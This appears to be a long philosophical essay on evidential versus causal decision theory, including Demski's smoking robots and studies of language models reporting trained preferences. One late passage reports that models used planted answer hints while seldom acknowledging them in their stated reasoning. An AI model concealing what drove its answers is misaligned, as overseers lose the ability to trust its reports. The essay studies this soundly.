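In Egan's button case, neither pressing nor leaving the button is ratifiable for Paul. If he decides to press it, he will think he is a psychopath, and if he decides not to, he will think pressing is safe. His decision is stable only if he presses with a probability of 1/22, because his chance of being a psychopath is then 1/11 and pressing is worth 0. A strict requirement of ratifiability would therefore commit him to a 1 in 22 chance of pressing, which seems odd. Under benchmark theory, which compares how far each act falls short, he should not press. David James Barnett's 2022 paper on "graded ratifiability" treats the condition as a matter of degree.

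Other recent work combines evidence from the choice with causal comparison. Fusco defends CDT against a dilemma that Ahmed and Adam Elga raise about agents whose acts follow from deterministic laws. The defense relies on decision dependence, which means that an act's prospects can change as the agent comes to expect that she will do it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and that some of Ahmed's cases support EDT. He proposes judging an option by how likely a good outcome is in possible situations where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. As in CEDT, the agent can't improve her assessment of an option by imagining a different past.

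### When knowing one's own probabilities makes the theories agree

Ratifiability began as a way to bring EDT closer to CDT. In *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski argues that ratifiability can remove the difference between them.

He gives both agents the same causal graph. The CDT agent uses its arrows, and the EDT agent uses only the probabilities it implies. The two can disagree only if something that directly influences the act is unobserved, since otherwise the act has nothing to reveal about its causes. Demski then adds a variable D, the agent's decision, which sets the probability of each act. He makes four assumptions:

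- The agent takes every act with a probability of at least ε.
- An act gets a probability above ε only if no other act has a higher expected utility. The EDT agent uses conditional expectations here, and the CDT agent uses causal ones.
- The agent knows D when it works out these expectations.
- Nothing influences the act directly except D.

Under these assumptions, D screens off the act from everything that influenced the decision. For any state s that the act can't affect,

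P(s | a, D) = P(s | D) = P(s | do(a), D)

The two agents therefore agree on the expected utility of every act, and a decision that is consistent for one is consistent for the other. There may be several consistent decisions, and Demski doesn't claim that the agents would settle on the same one.

An EDT agent that satisfies these assumptions and knows it has decided to abstain can still ask what would happen if it smoked, because it smokes with probability ε. But it has to treat smoking as an accident of exploration, which is no evidence about its motives. A commenter objected that an EDT agent would ordinarily take a different act as evidence of a different decision, and so as evidence about whatever caused that decision. The proof excludes this inference by holding D fixed.

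Demski's agents know their decision, D, and compare acts. He also accepts that if they compared different values of D instead, EDT and CDT could disagree again, because choosing one decision over another can be evidence about the past. He replies that an agent that already knows its decision assigns all other decisions probability zero, so it can't condition on them. An evidentialist who wants the million in Newcomb's problem could reasonably answer that this is a reason to deliberate before knowing D.

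The agent doesn't have to know its decision exactly. Demski sketches a version in which it knows its probabilities to within a small margin and its choices vary continuously with its beliefs. Its act can then reveal a little about what produced the decision, but it reveals less as the margin shrinks. The agent also doesn't need a randomizing device. Two people who are good at predicting each other at rock-paper-scissors have a reason to abandon any move they become sure of making, so they stay uncertain about their own moves without using one.

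The assumption that nothing but D influences the act is harder to accept. If smoke-lovers explored twice as often as the others, for example, smoking would be a sign of being a smoke-lover even to a robot that knew its decision. An EDT robot could then consistently go on abstaining, while a CDT robot in its place would smoke. Demski suggests that an agent that learned about causes by experimenting on the world wouldn't discover such an influence, because it would take its exploratory acts to be random. He admits the reply isn't strong.

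Demski later added a note to the essay saying that the termite letter had made him much less optimistic about its general approach. His framework can't represent the problem, because whether the letter comes depends on what the agent does after receiving it. Most people see at once that paying has no effect on termites, but an EDT agent that learned only by exploring wouldn't discover this, because whenever it paid on receiving the letter, the house would turn out to have no termites. Demski still didn't know where the ordinary idea of causation in this case came from or whether to trust it.

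### Robots that know how likely they are to smoke

Demski calls his proofs versions of the tickle defense, and his smoking robots example illustrates why. In the EDT equilibrium of the original case, non-smoke-lovers smoke at the exploration rate, ε, and smoke-lovers smoke at 1.5ε. If the robots know their own rates, a robot with a rate of 1.5ε can tell that it is a smoke-lover. It then smokes, because its utility is −90 if it smokes and −100 if it doesn't, so the equilibrium breaks down.

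Smoke-lovers can't avoid this by deciding to smoke only at the exploration rate. Neither that decision nor an exploratory cigarette would then reveal anything about a robot's type, so a smoke-lover would decide to smoke. In the only consistent pattern, smoke-lovers smoke except when they explore. Each knows that it has decided to smoke and concludes that the hunter is coming, so it has no reason to give up the cigarette under either EDT or CDT.

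Eells's defense required the agent to know her beliefs and desires. A robot that does not know its utility function needs to know only what it is inclined to do, and it can work out its desires from that. It might learn its inclinations from its source code, from experience, or from a decision rule that searches for a choice the robot would still make if it knew it was going to make it. Demski's original robots cannot learn their inclinations in any of these ways.

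A robot that knows its probabilities may still not know its type, as Treutlein's variant shows. Suppose that almost all smoke-lovers smoke, but one smoke-lover finds it has decided to abstain. Almost every other robot that has made this decision is a non-smoke-lover, so the robot concludes that it is probably one too. Given that belief, smoking is worth nearly −90, so it abstains. It knows its decision perfectly, and the decision is ratifiable, but the robot is wrong about its type. The tickle defense holds in full only when smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers decide differently and the robot decides as others of its type do.

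Philosophers have taken a similar approach to reconciling evidential and causal decision theory. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) notes that critics judged earlier attempts based on ratification and tickles to have failed. She extends Huttegger's newer account, in which evidential and causal agents reach agreement by deliberating.

### Agents built from logical inductors

Demski examined the same effect in agents that can learn what they tend to do. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them, and improves those probabilities as it runs longer. Since "this program will output 1" is such a statement, an agent built around an inductor can form good estimates of its own behavior.

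One design follows EDT and ranks acts by expected utility conditional on each act. Another, meant to follow CDT, ranks acts by expected utility conditional on taking each act by exploration, in the hope that exploratory acts have no link to the agent's motives. Both designs explore at times that the inductor can't predict much better than chance.

Demski gave the EDT agent a Newcomb problem in which the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. The closed box contains 10p, where p is the probability the inductor assigns to the agent leaving the visible money, and leaving that money costs 1. The agent knows p, so it comes to value leaving the money at 10p − 1 and taking everything at 10p. It therefore learns to take everything, which is CDT's answer. The agent learns nothing about the prediction from its choice, because it already knows its own tendency as well as the predictor does.

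The same thing happens when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, according to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Even if the agent starts out cooperating, its exploratory defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so it does better whenever it defects and learns to keep defecting. The opponent gradually learns to expect this, but the agent still treats the opponent's predictions as independent of its act.

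The CDT agent unexpectedly learns to pay, EDT's textbook answer, in a version of the termite letter where a rare disaster costs 2 and the predictor asks for 1. When the agent explores after getting the letter, it finds that paying always goes with no disaster and refusing always goes with a disaster.

Demski argues that these are still reasonable versions of EDT and CDT, and that ratifiability explains why their answers look swapped. The agent's self-knowledge screens off a predictor that knows no more about the agent than the agent does, so both designs treat its prediction as fixed. It doesn't screen off a predictor that knows the act exactly, and an agent that learns about causes by exploring will conclude that its act influences such a predictor. Both designs therefore leave the visible money if the prediction is perfect. Demski proposed that, in general, agents that know their own decisions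 must treat an event as an effect of the act if learning of it would still change their estimate of what they will do. Once a smoking robot knows its decision, learning its type wouldn't change that estimate, so the type remains a cause.

Demski conjectured that the two designs could settle on the same behavior whenever payoffs depend continuously on the act and on the agent's own probabilities for its acts. He has proved only one theorem comparing them, and it covers problems where the payoff depends only on the act.

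He later noticed that, under one method of exploring, these agents can also refuse to pay the letter writer, but for a reason he considered terrible. The method makes an agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. If an agent usually paid, and disasters were rare enough, nearly every letter would come because the agent was about to pay. On receiving one, it would be almost certain it would pay, and this certainty would make it refuse.

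## Whether a well-designed agent could be this ignorant, and whether the case counts if not

An agent built around a logical inductor can learn what it tends to do, which gives it much of the self-knowledge that the tickle defense requires. The smoking robots can't learn this about themselves, and in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* Demski admits that the robots are badly designed. An evidentialist could dismiss the case by claiming that good designers can always avoid this kind of ignorance and that a theory of choice doesn't have to serve agents that suffer from it, but both claims are disputable.

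### Seeing everything that goes into a decision

A commenter on Demski's essay argued that EDT and CDT coincide for any agent that can see its own internal state just before it calculates its decision. The commenter treated the act as a function of that state, x, and said that on an appropriate causal graph the only arrows into the act come from x. If the agent already knows x, then x screens off the act from its causes, as the decision D did for Demski's agents that knew their own probabilities, so cutting those arrows changes nothing.

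A smoking robot's internal state includes its utility function. If the robot had access to that state, it would know its type, and the smoke-lovers would smoke under either theory.

Demski found the claim plausible but not obvious. He doubted that every appropriate causal graph has this shape, because nobody has a good account of what such graphs look like for an agent that is uncertain about logic and mathematics. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her prediction by running the agent's own function f on the agent's internal state x. The agent can know x perfectly and still not know f(x), because it hasn't finished calculating. It then learns f(x) from its choice, and so learns about the prediction. A graph with arrows only from x to the act and from x to the prediction leaves this out. Functional decision theory uses a graph in which the output f(x) has its own arrows to both,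 so knowing x doesn't screen off the act from the prediction.

The commenter replied that a graph is probably wrong if it has anything other than an arrow from x to f(x), but allowed that this might be mistaken. Either way, separating the two theories requires a plausible graph of another shape or an agent that can't see its own internal state. The commenter thought it reasonable to call such an agent badly designed.

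The commenter made this claim only about updateless agents, which refuse to pay the writer of the termite letter. An EDT agent who decides case by case pays no matter how well she knows herself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she refuses only if her probability of paying falls to zero, so that she never evaluates paying. They object that a theory can't claim to be the right account of rational choice if it works only after someone else has found the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it. Critics of ordinary EDT can therefore use the termite letter without assuming an ignorant agent.

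### A mission and an optional calculation

The same commenter offered an example that was meant to separate CDT from EDT without an obviously bad design. An agent is considering a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. Not trying is worth 0. The agent thinks success and failure equally likely, but for a cost of 10 it can run a calculation that will move its estimate of success to either 1 percent or 99 percent. It will then try only if the answer is 99. Under CDT:

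U(calculate first) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

U(try without calculating) = 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450

So a CDT agent calculates first. The commenter claimed that EDT agents couldn't all do the same. If they did, every attempt at the mission would follow a favorable result. An agent that supposed it was trying would infer that its chance of success was 99 percent, and would value trying without the calculation at

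0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89

Skipping the calculation is worth 89 and calculating first is worth 34.5, so the agent would skip it. The commenter expected EDT agents to calculate most of the time and sometimes try without calculating. The cost of 10 only serves to give the agent something to decide. If the calculation were free, calculating first would be worth 44.5, which is still less than 89.

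Demski answered that EDT isn't nearly this bad. An EDT agent wouldn't wag dogs' tails to make the dogs happy, as he thinks many people imagine. It conditions on its own act of wagging the tail, and there is no reason to expect that to go with a happy dog. In the same way, it conditions on trying when it knows that it hasn't run the calculation. If it explores, it will sometimes try without running the calculation and see that it does badly, so it will run the calculation every time except when it is exploring.

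The agent would make this mistake only if it couldn't remember whether it had just calculated. Suppose it kept a single record of all its attempts, and let w be the share made without calculating. By that record, trying is worth 89 − 539w, which falls to 34.5 when w is about 10 percent. The agent would settle into skipping the calculation about one time in 19, and its average payoff would drop from 34.5 to about 9, a large loss.

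The commenter later conceded that the example conflated two ways of dividing the process into action and computation, but still thought it gave a fair idea of how badly designed an agent has to be before CDT and EDT recommend different actions. The commenter had also noted that the mission agent differs from the robots. The mission agent doesn't know its chance of success because the chance is hard to compute, so it can't use that number in its decision, whereas a robot uses its utility function to decide without knowing what the function is.

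### Cosmic rays and slips of the hand

Later in 2017, Demski looked for unobserved inputs that would arise more naturally than the robots' ignorance. One candidate is hardware failure. A cosmic ray can change the result of a computer's calculation, and this can't be predicted even with full access to the computer's state before the calculation.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which this causes trouble for EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a medical check that costs $1,000. Suppose an EDT agent is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she took the $100, it would almost certainly be because a ray had hit her, so she values taking the $100 at 100 − 1,000 = −900 and takes the $1. This confirms her expectation, so the pattern sustains itself. If she had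 been almost certain of taking the $100, that would have sustained itself too. A CDT agent takes the $100 either way. The EDT agent who takes the $1 closely resembles the smoke-lovers, because she turns down the better option only to avoid learning about damage that her choice can't affect.

Demski nevertheless didn't think the cosmic-ray case favored CDT. A damaged machine often ought to behave differently from a sound one, for example by shutting itself down. If a machine is about to do something it would hardly ever do when working properly, it should suspect a fault. CDT may cut the link between action and fault that the machine needs to draw this conclusion. In the choice between $1 and $100, the damage is the same whatever the agent does, so it can safely ignore what its action indicates about damage, but it can't do so when the right act depends on whether it is damaged. The smoking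 robots and Treutlein's variant differ in the same way.

Demski's rule, CEDT, requires that a choice still be the best intervention given the evidence that you made it. An act that strongly indicated damage would fail this test, because shutting down would then look better. He left open whether this would make a machine that a ray had actually hit less likely to perform the act. He advised repeating calculations and keeping redundant copies of memory, and not expecting a decision theory to protect against faults.

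A fault can also be correlated with something the agent cares about. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither informs than if both do. Each believes that the other reasons much as he does. Armendt grants for the sake of argument that self-knowledge removes the resulting correlation between their choices, so an EDT prisoner decides to inform. But a prisoner may also slip, choosing to inform but ending up silent, or the reverse. Each believes that his tendency to slip is highly correlated with the other's.

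A slip doesn't come from the prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation, so knowing all of these doesn't screen it off from what the other prisoner does. If he stays silent after deciding to inform, the other prisoner has probably slipped as well. His own silence is therefore good news, and EDT recommends it again. Exploration had the same effect on the robots when smoke-lovers explored more often than non-smoke-lovers. An engineer can make slips rare, but Armendt is surely right that a rational human will not carry out every choice perfectly and should know it. Slips usually make no difference, because most people's slips are unrelated to what is at stake.

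### Whether the agent's own logic is consistent

Sam Eisenstat, in conversation with Demski, suggested the consistency of the agent's own logic as an input that is harder to observe than a utility function. An inconsistent logic proves every statement, including false ones, so an agent that chooses by looking for proofs needs its logic to be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, however well it is engineered.

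In 2019 Demski presented a problem of this kind called Troll Bridge. An agent would benefit from crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because the agent's logic is inconsistent. Otherwise the troll will leave it alone. The agent works out what each act would lead to by proving it. Suppose there were a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent and also proved that crossing was good, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement. So the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion and never crosses, even though the bridge was safe.

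The agent treats crossing as evidence that its logic is inconsistent, although crossing couldn't make it inconsistent. When Demski discussed Eisenstat's suggestion in 2017, he thought this problem called for CDT-like reasoning. If the consistency of the logic counts as a cause of the act, cutting the causal arrow from the consistency to the act removes the false threat.

Demski wasn't sure that the consistency of a logic belongs in a causal graph as a cause. He also wasn't sure that the problem would arise for an agent built by the best available methods, because Eisenstat's version for agents that use probabilities was incompatible with logical induction. Still, of the candidates so far, this is the most plausible example of ignorance that a designer can't remove. It doesn't help justify the robots' ignorance, since a designer could let a robot read its own utility function.

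### How much self-knowledge is enough

People are a more ordinary example. Philosophers call a mental state luminous if you can always know you are in it when you are. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* says that uncertainty about one's own credences, utilities and available acts is "not only possible, it is actual". So someone who understands decision theory perfectly may still not know what she ought to do.

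In the version of the tickle defense that Arif Ahmed gives in a 2014 book, the agent has to know only enough about her current beliefs and desires to make the act irrelevant as evidence. That could be far less than full self-knowledge, so an evidentialist who follows Ahmed can say that the defense covers many agents who know themselves imperfectly.

The robot example lets us put a number on "enough". Suppose each robot has a faint feeling about its type that is right with probability c, and conditions on this feeling before choosing. The robots that feel like smoke-lovers then form their own population, in which a share c really are smoke-lovers. As before, the smoke-lovers in this population hardly smoke if c is below 90 percent, and each smokes with probability 10 − 9/c if c is above 90 percent. Smoke-lovers with the wrong feeling hardly smoke, so when c is above 90 percent, the share of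 all smoke-lovers that smoke is c × (10 − 9/c), or 10c − 9.

| How often the feeling is right | Smoke-lovers that smoke |
|---|---|
| 90% or less | Almost none |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | All, except when exploring |

A feeling that is right nine times in ten is good introspection by most standards, but here it has no effect. If smoking were worth only 1 to a smoke-lover, the feeling would have to be right more than 99 times in 100 to have any effect. A craving that is imperfectly correlated with the lesion doesn't cause this problem, because the agent is certain that she has the craving. The robot, however, is uncertain about the desire itself, and its act still depends on the desire it actually has.

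Evidentialists therefore need to explain how an agent comes to know her desires so well. Khan reports that Huttegger thinks neither Eells nor Richard Jeffrey explained this adequately. Others had used models of deliberation to argue that the tickle defense fails. Huttegger argues that, if deliberation is adequately understood, some deliberative processes make the defense work. He calls his proposal modest.

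In his 2026 essay *coherent care*, Demski points to a different source of self-knowledge. He writes that agents may lack introspective access to their beliefs, preferences or decision procedure, but that they should still learn about their own behavior over time, and that this is enough for the tickle defense. The smoking robots would learn slowly this way. With exploration at 1 in 500, a smoke-lover in the original equilibrium smokes three times in a thousand choices and a non-smoke-lover twice. Even if a robot faced the same choice repeatedly and remembered what it had done, it would need thousands of choices to tell its type from its own record, though it would eventually find out. So a long-lived agent with a memory isn't permanently in the robots' position, although an agent that has to choose early in its life may be.

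### Advice for imperfect agents

David Lewis thought in 1981 that the question would remain open even if good design could remove every kind of ignorance that matters. He was willing to grant that a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, never faces a case in which the tickle defense fails. But he saw no reason to limit decision theory to such agents. We can also ask what it would be rational for a partly rational agent to do, and whether his own way of deciding will lead him to do it. The smoking robots calculate without error and lack only self-knowledge, so they fit Lewis's description of a partly rational agent well.

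In *coherent care*, Demski traces Lewis's position to a view of decision theory as advice. An adviser works with the client she has, flaws included. Demski prefers to think of a decision theory as something a designer puts into an agent, and a designer doesn't introduce flaws on purpose. He calls a decision problem "calibrated" for an agent if what the agent expects matches what happens, and he thinks something is wrong with judging a theory by how an agent performs when the agent's beliefs aren't calibrated. He admits that real agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, but he would give up the calibration requirement only if he could replace it with realistic guarantees about what an agent will learn.

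Demski doesn't apply this standard to his own robots, and it is not obvious whether they meet it. In equilibrium, robots of both types expect about −50 from abstaining. This is correct on average over all the robots that abstain, but every smoke-lover among them gets −100 and every non-smoke-lover gets 0, so no robot gets what it expected. The robots' expectations are therefore calibrated if we check them all together and miscalibrated if we check each type separately. *Coherent care* represents an agent's point of view by its probabilities and utilities together, which suggests checking each type separately. By that test, Demski would now have some reason to set aside the case he built against EDT in 2017. Treutlein gave much the same reason when he said that the robots combine probabilities and utilities inconsistently.

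Philosophers had argued over a similar defense of EDT long before. Eells and Elliott Sober, replying to examples like van Fraassen's, proposed that an agent should regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome. They argued that an agent who thinks something will force his act to match the outcome, however he deliberates, shouldn't treat his problem as one of rational choice. They allowed that CDT may give better answers in such cases, but only to the extent that standards of rational decision don't apply there.

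Armendt accepts this for the extreme case, where the agent can end up performing only one act whatever he decides. But a prisoner who slips occasionally is far from that case. His decision still greatly affects what he does, so a theory of choice ought to guide him. Even if the standards applied to him only to some degree, EDT would still be failing in a problem where they applied to that degree. Armendt's reply also applies to the robots. A robot's choice almost always determines whether it smokes, and smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover, so advice about whether to smoke seems to have a point.

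An evidentialist could still say the right advice for such a robot is to find out what it wants. But a robot that can't find out still has to choose, so Lewis's question remains.

### Whether ignorance excuses the choice

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to EDT, considered Demski's case in 2021. He thought it was a strong condition to require that every input to a decision be transparent to the agent, and he cited the robots as a worked example of EDT giving the intuitively wrong answer when that condition fails. He also reported a reply by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argues that any decision procedure, however good, can make choices that look bad if it is missing a critical fact. Carlsmith wasn't sure that this was enough. Abstaining looks like a mistake that an agent ought to be able to avoid even if it is uncertain about its own psychology.

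Carlsmith's doubt seems justified in this case. Not knowing a fact is a good excuse when knowing it would have changed the choice. A CDT smoke-lover in Treutlein's variant has that excuse, but an EDT smoke-lover in Demski's case doesn't, because it would smoke no matter what it read on the hunter's list.

Carlsmith also uses a test that helps to separate the robots from Newcomb's problem. Imagine playing Newcomb's problem over and over with toy money before you play for real. Whenever you leave the visible $1,000, the closed box turns out to be full, and you soon feel that you can decide what is in it. Now give a smoke-lover the same kind of practice. It can abstain a thousand times, and the hunter will come a thousand times. The link between smoking and destruction holds across the population but disappears when one robot varies its own behavior. So someone who leaves the $1,000 because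 of the practice rounds has no similar reason to abstain with the robots. (The practice would also teach the robot its type, which is the very thing Demski's design keeps from it.)

None of this led Carlsmith to give up EDT for CDT, which he rejects because a CDT agent would betray an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. But he noticed that the more thoroughly an evidentialist repairs EDT so that the tickle defense always works, the closer it comes to CDT. This was a problem for him because he was interested in EDT largely because EDT agents leave the $1,000 and cooperate with their copies. The termite letter troubled him more than any other counterexample.

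### Reasons and verdicts

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, criticizes the use of such cases in general, arguing that a strong intuition about what to do in some problem is not a reason for doing it. When you judge that you should smoke, you claim that you have decisive reasons to smoke, and only those reasons could justify the judgment. The intuition is useful for finding them, but we then have to ask whether they are convincing in their own right. DiGiovanni compares the usual method to fitting a curve, since a theorist collects verdicts and then looks for a rule that reproduces them. He gives Demski's essay as an example, quoting its remark that the new problem "is solved correctly by CDT".

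The charge is only partly fair to Demski, who does give a reason, that smoking doesn't increase a robot's chance of being hunted down. But this is a version of the reason DiGiovanni finds behind the smoking lesion intuition, that making decisions isn't about managing the news, and he doesn't think that reason settles the matter. He also feels strongly that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself because the copy is logically guaranteed to do whatever he does, which sounds like managing the news too. If nobody can explain why the guarantee matters without appealing to the value of good news, and the independent case for EDT is strong enough, he may accept news management after all, and would then have to say that the smoke-lovers were right to abstain.

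If DiGiovanni is right, the robots' bad design matters less than it seemed. A case used to illustrate a reason can do so with an artificial agent as well as with a natural one. Demski's case illustrates this reason more clearly than the original story does, because it doesn't depend on statistics that EDT agents would fail to produce. By the same argument, though, a better-designed robot that made the same choice wouldn't refute EDT either.

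He would not treat the robots' results as settling the question. He holds that we can't choose a decision theory just by asking which one performs best, because what counts as performing better under uncertainty depends on the theory. For the robots, the theories differ on whether to compare smoke-lovers only with each other or all abstainers with all smokers. Anyone who prefers the first comparison must think that a robot's type should be held fixed when we evaluate its act, and an evidentialist who conditions on the act alone has not accepted that.

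## Whether learned AI agents would reason like the smoking robots

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski said that the robots' design was bad but not unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of the time. He gave no argument for this. Researchers have since studied what AI systems can report about their own preferences and how these systems learn in problems like Newcomb's, so we can now check parts of his remark separately.

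A learned agent would make the robots' mistake only if all of these were true:

- Its goals affect what it chooses.
- It doesn't know what those goals are when it chooses.
- Something that matters to it depends on its goals and not on its act.
- It treats a possible act as evidence about its goals, and counts the good or bad news for or against the act.

A smoke-lover would smoke if it knew its type or treated its act as an intervention. It would also smoke if the hunter picked his victims at random, because smoking would then be no sign that he was coming.

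Training seems more likely than deliberate design to produce goals that an agent doesn't know it has. An engineer who writes a utility function can also write a description of it into the agent's beliefs. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until it makes the desired choices, and this doesn't require the network to contain a description of the preferences it has acquired. In assistance games, by contrast, designers deliberately build the uncertainty into the agent's beliefs. Demski's August 2017 essay *Stable Pointers to Value*, which links back to the robots, discusses the related problem of directing an agent towards values that nobody can write down.

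### Reporting a preference learned from examples

Experimenters can train a language model to have a new preference, using examples that never state it, and then ask the model to describe the preference. Betley and colleagues did this with broad tendencies, as *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) recounts. They trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, and the models could then report the tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt hinted at it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained on insecure code that could state "The code I write is insecure".

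Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could also report preferences in detail. They trained summer 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers assigned each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

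The experimenters then estimated the weights that each model was using from a fresh set of choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model couldn't work out the answer by rereading its own choices, and since the weights were random, common sense about condos didn't help either. The correlations were as follows:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
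|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices, compared with the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights, compared with weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The training on reports used half of the characters, and the last row gives the results for the other half. This training also improved reports about choices for new characters, where the models relied on preferences they already had. For those choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

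These models are less ignorant than the robots, but they may still be too ignorant for the tickle defense to work. On Demski's payoffs, a robot's feeling about its type changes how smoke-lovers behave only if it is right more than nine times in ten. Suppose a model had to judge only whether its weight on smoking was positive or negative. If reported and actual weights followed a joint normal distribution centered on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would give the right sign about 68 percent of the time, and a correlation of 0.75 about 77 percent. To be right nine times in ten, the model would need a correlation of about 0.95.

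This conversion is rough because Plunkett and colleagues drew their weights uniformly, and a model that reported an extreme weight would be right about its sign more often than average. A few smoke-lovers with very strong reports could therefore smoke with confidence. Most smoke-lovers who reasoned as the robots do would still abstain, even if their reports were as accurate as the best human reports.

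### Preferences that affect choices but not reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, on examples that contained only choices, and tested the models at several checkpoints during training. At checkpoint 1,000, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, the correlation between choices and intended preferences had risen to 0.92, and the correlation between reports and choices had risen to 0.83.

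The early checkpoint therefore had preferences that it acted on but could hardly report. Smaller models stayed that way. In the Qwen3 family, models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The 4 and 8 billion parameter models gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices. In a second family, Gemma, again only the larger of two models reported its preferences well, though without the long delay.

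To see what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters from successive layers of the network. The removal affected the later checkpoint five or six layers sooner than it affected the other. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for its existing machinery to put it into words. In a further experiment that supports this, a model with 14 billion parameters couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

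They then trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported the character's preferences accurately. In the accurate models, the adapter weights that mattered most for choosing and the weights that mattered most for reporting were both concentrated around layer 38. In the inaccurate models, the reporting weights were still around layer 38, but the choosing weights were around layer 49. A measure of similarity between the two sets of weights averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

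The inaccurate models resemble Demski's robots, whose decision module uses a utility function that never reaches the epistemic module. In the models, this separation arose from ordinary training on choices without anyone designing it, which supports Demski's claim that his design was not unrealistic. But in the largest Qwen3 model, more training of the same kind mostly removed the separation, so it may be temporary in capable models.

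The comparison has limits. A smoke-lover needs a belief about its type that it can use when reasoning about the hunter. A numerical report in a separate conversation tests for such a belief only indirectly. A preference missing from a model's reports might still affect its other predictions. The preferences also belonged to fictitious characters, and a model that can't report what Macbeth wants in a condo may know more about its own goals.

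### A tendency and the cause of a particular choice

A model might report a preference accurately without having observed it affect its choices. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether their models were introspecting, since training on choices could also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly suggests that an accurate report might be a stored fact about the model, retrieved when someone asks. It also finds that in the experimental designs it examines, a linear probe, a very simple classifier, matches the models' performance using only the representation of the input text.

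Researchers who study introspection therefore ask for more than accuracy. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes criteria from Jack Lindsey, including grounding, which requires the report to depend causally on the internal state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. Another criterion is that the report must come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

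A smoke-lover needs only a reliable stored fact about its type for the tickle defense to work, so the defense doesn't require introspection in this strict sense. The robot could have learned the fact by watching its decision module or from a label on its casing. Grounding matters if the goal can change, because further training could alter a model's preferences without updating its stored description. A smoke-lover with a non-smoke-lover's description would be confidently wrong about the hunter.

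A stored description may also cover some preferences, such as a model's attitude to risk, and not others. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a single adapter of the smallest possible kind was enough to give a model accurate knowledge of a trained behavior. But the knowledge was specific to a domain, and the model represented it differently for each task.

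Knowing the cause of a particular choice is harder, and an influence outside an agent's known beliefs and desires can make its act evidence again, as slips did for van Fraassen's prisoners. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models used hints about the answer that experimenters had planted in the prompt, but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Similarly, participants in experiments by Nisbett and Wilson confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. A model can condition on a hint it doesn't mention, because the hint is part of its input, but it can't condition on an unnoticed influence inside the network.

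Evidence is mixed on whether models have access to facts about themselves that an outside observer lacks. According to the same survey, a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. Lindsey added a pattern of activity to a model's internal state, such as one corresponding to writing in capital letters, to test whether the model's reports depended on that state. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes his result as a demonstration of privileged access. But Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences, and found that a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

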